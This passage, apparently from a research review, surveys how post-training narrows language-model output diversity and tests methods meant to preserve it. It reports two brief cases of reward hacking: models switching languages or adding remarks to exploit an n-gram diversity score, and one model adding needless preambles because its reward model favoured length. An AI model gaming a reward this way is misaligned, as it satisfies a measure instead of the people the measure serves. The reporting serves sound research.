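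The share of the drop in diversity that remained among correct answers depended on the task. It was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set format, 57 to 64% on maths, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems. This method doesn't apply to stories and contested values, where a loss of variety is most worrying, because no program can mark an answer correct. On one set of questions about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity.

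Narrowing among correct answers can be costly when people sample a model repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the tiny gain to near-identical answers, but a model that is already right 93% of the time has at most 7 points to gain. Their algebra results allow a fairer comparison. Two models each got about 49% right, and the one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the other. (The less varied one was a Think model answering without its usual reasoning, so the match isn't perfect.)

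In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), SFT raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed, but the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed fell quickly, and later RL did not restore it. This is further evidence that training removes useful answers along with errors, since losing only wrong answers would not make success across several attempts less likely.

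In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case on the other side, arguing that variety should be counted only among usable outputs. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work, and all 8 do different things. Another writes 30 working programs that do only 12 different things. The second model repeats itself far more, but its user gets 12 different working programs instead of 8.

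Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described an input and let the model decide what to do with it. They drew 32 programs per task, checked which ones ran without errors, and treated two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs on every test. They report differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. Models with an RL stage scored 2.5 higher than SFT models on usable diversity because they produced many more working programs. Among working programs alone, the RL models were less diverse by 3.1. Some of the RL models had also gone through DPO, so the figures don't isolate the effect of RL.

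The results for 100 story prompts look similar but depend more on the scoring. A judge model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and the score multiplied the distance between two stories by both quality ratings. If average quality rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the product of the two ratings quadruples, so the distance between stories could shrink to a quarter before the score fell below its original value. Someone who wants a few good premises may accept that loss of variety, but it is a bigger problem for a publisher who receives thousands of stories from people using the same model. The advantage may also shrink beyond 32 samples, since a model that repeats itself could run out of new results while a less reliable one keeps producing them.

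### Comparing models with people

A base model isn't always the right standard for how varied answers should be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people instead. They used the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

C(p) = Σ p(y)².

For four equally common answers, the collision probability is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. Dividing the model's collision probability by the human one gives a ratio of 1 when model and human answers are equally varied. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

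The researchers asked four small instruction-tuned models questions from three large opinion surveys, with each prompt describing a demographic group. Three of the models started out too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches, two of the four models started out more varied than human programmers.

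Skobelev and colleagues then used SFT to train the models on real survey answers. A small amount of data could make the ratio worse, and one model's ratio on an American survey rose to 2.2 before it recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that matches the human distribution closely enough must match its diversity. The bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1. They did not test RLHF, but their results make it hard to argue that fine-tuning narrows a model regardless of the data.

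### Whether prompts can still bring out other views

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a model that gives one view by default can still give another when asked. They used everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side and then gave them new questions, sometimes with an explicit instruction to answer from the other side.

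Under SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. Their ability to take the other side when instructed faded more slowly, but it was close to zero in Llama 3.1 by the end of training. DPO and RLHF had both effects too. A weaker KL penalty made the loss of this ability worse, as the formula for the optimum suggests, whereas Kirk and colleagues found the opposite for diversity. The results may differ because Dierking and colleagues could calculate the average reward and the penalty exactly over the listed answers, while training on free text requires estimating them from samples.

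The models had mostly stopped recognising which answer matched the opposing view, and only a small share of failures looked like refusals. A short round of SFT on recognition questions brought the Llama models from near zero to over 90% at both recognising the right answer and following the instruction, while their default view mostly stayed in place. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery, but its speed suggests that training had made the other view hard to elicit without erasing it. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

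### How much of the loss to attribute to RLHF

Kirk and colleagues provide good evidence that RLHF can cause a large loss of per-input diversity, because they started from the same SFT model and used a reward fitted to human choices. Their result supports the 2023 survey's claim that RL contributes to mode collapse, but it doesn't show that RL causes most of the sameness in a released chatbot. In Olmo's Think models, SFT on narrow data removed far more diversity than any later stage did.

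RLHF may not account for a fixed share of the diversity loss. DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity after narrow SFT and 23% after broader SFT, probably in large part because the narrower model had less diversity left after SFT. For the same reason, RLHF could appear to reduce diversity only slightly in one pipeline and severely in another. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would apply SFT to one base model with several datasets of different breadth, then run RLHF on each resulting model with the same human preference data.

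## Tests of training methods meant to preserve diversity

Researchers have tried to make models more varied by changing the penalty, the preference data or the reward. In their own tests, each change produced more varied answers than standard preference training, but the size of the gain and the loss in quality depend heavily on the task and the baseline.

### Changing the penalty

The KL penalty has two parts:

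β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π, π_ref) − β · H(π).

The KL penalty has two parts, both multiplied by β. The first penalizes cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y|x) · log π_ref(y|x), which is high when the model gives answers that are rare under the reference model. The second rewards entropy. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from the reference therefore also weakens the reward for variety.

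*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) introduces Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy of the model's outputs its own weight, α. The method's optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α), which is the usual RLHF optimum when α = β. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers that the reference model gives with equal probability, standard RLHF at β = 0.1 raises the 4:1 odds to the tenth power, so the model gives the majority's choice about a million times as often as the other answer. With α = 1, the odds stay at 4:1, matching the split among raters.

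In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values of α between β and 1. They suspect the reason is noise in the data. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of the training sets, probably often by accident, and a model that matches the raters' split would also learn their mistakes.

The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability of 35% and its second-best 30%. The best answer shares its first token with nine weaker answers whose probabilities total 35%, while no other answer starts with the second-best's first token. An ordinary temperature of 2, applied at each token, lowers the best answer to 15% and raises the second-best to 40%, because the best answer has nine competitors at its second token. Applying the same temperature to whole answers gives 20% and 19%, so the best answer remains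 more likely than the second-best.

Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO-style version of Soft Preference Learning, without an RL step, on Mistral-7B. They compared their models with a DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, pairing each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat DPO with sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens. Quality still fell as α rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense.

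Standard DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems. On hard grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. Soft Preference Learning also reduced calibration error on multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy, and at higher settings of α the error fell below that of the starting SFT model.

Other researchers propose replacing the standard KL penalty with a different measure of distance between the trained model and the reference model. The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained model's answers, while the reversed version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers and becomes infinite if the trained model gives any of them zero probability. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing the right measure is a powerful way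 to keep reasoning models diverse, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss of diversity to the standard version.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that the penalty's strength and the gaps between rewards matter more than the penalty's direction. In the earlier four-answer example with β = 0.05, the favoured answer would get 71% of the probability under the reversed penalty and 76% under the standard one. Their argument concerns the optimum, so the direction could still matter in a run that stops before reaching it.

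### Changing the preference data

DPO usually learns from pairs that contrast the highest-scoring answer in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the training loss and change the pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model generates a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A threshold ρ picks out a group near the top of the range of scores and another near the bottom.
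3. From the top group, the method takes the most unusual answer as the preferred one. From the bottom group, it takes the most ordinary as the rejected one.
4. DPO trains on that pair.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if another language model picks it out as different. At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO.

"Diverse Preference Optimization" first tested its method, DivPO, by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and job. Before DivPO training, more than 10% of the names were Astrid. The paper measured diversity across 10,000 outputs by dividing the number of different values by the number of correctly formatted answers, then averaging the result over the three attributes. The original model scored 24%. DPO that generated fresh pairs during training reduced this to 9%, while the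 equivalent DivPO raised it to 54%, with a slightly higher quality score than DPO's. The paper's headline figure of 45.6% more diverse is the gap between DPO and DivPO in percentage points; in relative terms, the increase is more than sixfold. This was an easy test for DivPO because training and evaluation used the same single prompt, and any correctly formatted person counted as a good answer.

The paper's second main result, a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO with a 6.4% drop in quality, comes from a task in which the model only listed five words for a story with a given title. When the researchers gave these words to the original Llama model and had it write full paragraphs, the advantage over DPO shrank to 15% more unique words at the same setting, and the quality score was about 2% lower. At the most permissive setting, the stories had 30% more unique words and scored about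 7% lower. Varied keywords evidently produced somewhat more varied stories, but unique-word counts don't measure whether the plots differed.

### Changing the reward

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that rewards each answer partly for differing from other answers to the same prompt. Darling generates eight answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity. For example, if two of four jokes use the same pun, those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two each have a diversity of 1.

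Darling prevents collapse by lowering an answer's reward as its kind becomes more common. Suppose a prompt has two kinds of answer, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Ordinary RL without a KL penalty would end with only the first kind. Darling would multiply each answer's quality by the other kind's share of the output, so the two rewards would be equal when the better kind made up 60% of the output (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6). Training would settle at this 60/40 split.

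Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 real chatbot prompts, using a reward model to score quality. Their RL algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Distinct answers" is the average number of different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended questions. The win rate comes from GPT-4o's comparisons of answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions.

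| Version | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| Standard GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| GRPO without rescaling | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Darling kept the starting model's variety, while standard GRPO lost more than half of it. A starting model with 70 billion parameters gave 2.95 distinct answers, compared with 2.31 after GRPO training and 4.26 after Darling training, so Darling can also make a released model's answers more varied.

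Darling's gain in quality is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Standard GRPO divides the difference between each answer's score and the group average by the spread of scores in the group. When all the answers are about equally good, this magnifies small and mostly random differences. Darling omits this rescaling. When GRPO omits it too, Darling's lead in win rate falls from 6.5 points to 2.6. On creative-writing prompts from another benchmark, the two methods are then almost level, at 68.8% and 68.1%. Removing the rescaling explains much less of the gain in diversity, since that change alone raised the number of distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28.

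The researchers also used Darling to train Qwen models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on competition maths, using a program to check the answers. Compared with GRPO, Darling raised the chance of a correct first attempt by 3.5 and 1.9 points respectively, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points.

Li and colleagues tested a cruder diversity score on the same problems, rewarding four-token sequences that appeared in no other answer. The model often responded by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its first-attempt accuracy fell slightly below GRPO's. Training will exploit any gap between a diversity score and the variety people want, just as it exploits errors in a reward model.

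GX-Chen and colleagues avoid measuring diversity at all. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer and chooses as an anchor the good answer z that has the highest probability under the reference model. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(x,z) + β · [ log π_ref(y|x) · (−1) + log π_ref(z|x) ],

so answers that are rarer under the reference model earn more. In the formula for the optimum, this bonus exactly cancels the differences in reference probability, and all good answers become equally likely.

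Very small changes to the rewards can even out the probabilities of correct answers. Suppose three correct answers have reference probabilities of 40, 30 and 20%, a wrong answer has 10%, and β is 0.05. Adding 0.014 to the second answer's reward and 0.035 to the third's gives each correct answer a third of the output. With equal rewards, the split would have been about 44, 33 and 22%.

The paper's summary reports more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. The method has an inherent drawback, because an excellent story and one that barely passes the threshold get the same probability. It also equalises the probability of exact wordings rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand acceptable phrasings would still appear far more often than one with ten.

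*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides an answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group. On three sets of puzzles with many valid solutions, the method raised the share of solutions the model found from 16% to 44%, 32% to 90%, and 9.5% to 61%. It requires answers that a program can match and count.

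*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests mode-conditioned training, in which one model is prompted to answer in six numbered roles. Each answer that passes a quality threshold is rewarded for differing from the most similar other answer. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before the training.

### A comparison on one model

*Forty Shades of Blue* also retested DivPO and Darling on Qwen3-8B. The table shows results with the model's written reasoning switched off. Embedding distance is averaged over four sets of open-ended tasks, and accuracy over seven standard benchmarks.

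| Version | Embedding distance | Average accuracy | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.16 | 62.9% | 84.5% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 66.2% | 80.5% |
| Darling, original prompts | 0.23 | 62.7% | 77.9% |
| Darling, mixed prompts | 0.31 | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| Mode-conditioned | 0.42 | 73.2% | 86.7% |

Both older methods increased diversity on a new model, but the loss in quality was less predictable. Darling lost 21 points on school maths when used with a different mixture of training prompts. On the task of proposing new research papers, its embedding distance more than tripled while its quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33, so some of the added variety probably came from bad answers.

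The mode-conditioned model's lead calls for some caution because its developers ran the comparison. Most of its gain in average accuracy came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, and with written reasoning switched on, the average rose by only one point. The method also showed a form of reward hacking, in which a model from another family learned to open its answers with needless preambles because the reward model gave long responses higher scores.

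### Asking for several answers at once

Users can't retrain a finished chatbot, but they can change how they prompt it. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. A model that always gives its most likely response will tell the same joke whenever users ask for one. If they ask for five, its most likely response is a list, and a sensible list contains five different jokes.

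Zhang and colleagues, whom *Forty Shades of Blue* cites on this point, trace part of the loss of diversity to biases in preference data. In their account, raters tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward model learns to favour answers that were already likely. If this adds a bonus of a · log π_ref(y|x) to the reward, the optimum becomes proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1 + a/β) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

where r is now the reward without the bias. The reference probabilities rise to a power above one, which sharpens them even when all the answers are equally good. If a equals β, the power is 2, and shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% become about 53, 30, 13 and 3%.

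The bias can be small. At β = 0.05, the first answer's bonus exceeds the fourth's by 0.07, which corresponds to only 51.7% of raters preferring the first, a preference that would be hard to notice in any single comparison. MARA's bonus has the opposite sign, so it works against this effect.

Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their tests of Olmo that changes at inference time, when people use the trained model, cannot undo the loss of diversity on their own. But they tested removing the model's written reasoning, which is quite different from asking it for a list. The Qwen comparison included another prompting method, String Seed of Thought, which adds random strings to the model's reasoning as a source of variation. With reasoning switched on, this method raised the average embedding distance from 0.17 to 0.23, about as much as DivPO did, and hardly changed average accuracy.

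The same prompt lowered the quality score on NoveltyBench from 4.90 to 0.46 and accuracy on a test of following precise instructions from 80% to 62%. Li and colleagues cite two broader evaluations in which prompting for diversity also often lowered quality. Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems reasonable if it means that prompts don't reliably recover useful variety, but too strong if it means that they recover nothing. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training showed that how much a prompt can recover also depends on what training has left accessible.

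### Unwanted variety, larger models and adoption

Many questions have one right answer, and rewarding a model for varying its answers to them can do harm. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, suppose the second answer is a plausible falsehood that the reward model fails to recognise. Darling's reward would keep it at 40% of the output. Scoring answers with a program that gives wrong ones zero avoids this problem, but most chatbot questions have no such program. Mode-conditioned training partly solves the problem, because people can leave out the role number when they want a single best answer.

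None of the language models in these experiments had more than 70 billion parameters, and most had 7 or 8 billion. Larger models may be harder to fix. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that the trade-off between instruction following and diversity in SFT worsens with scale. Its remedy adds descriptions of meaning to pretraining documents, much earlier than the other methods start, so a developer can't simply apply it to an existing model.

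Researchers at Meta developed both DivPO and Darling but present them as experiments on models that were already public. Companies publish too little about their post-training for outsiders to tell whether any leading chatbot uses such a method.
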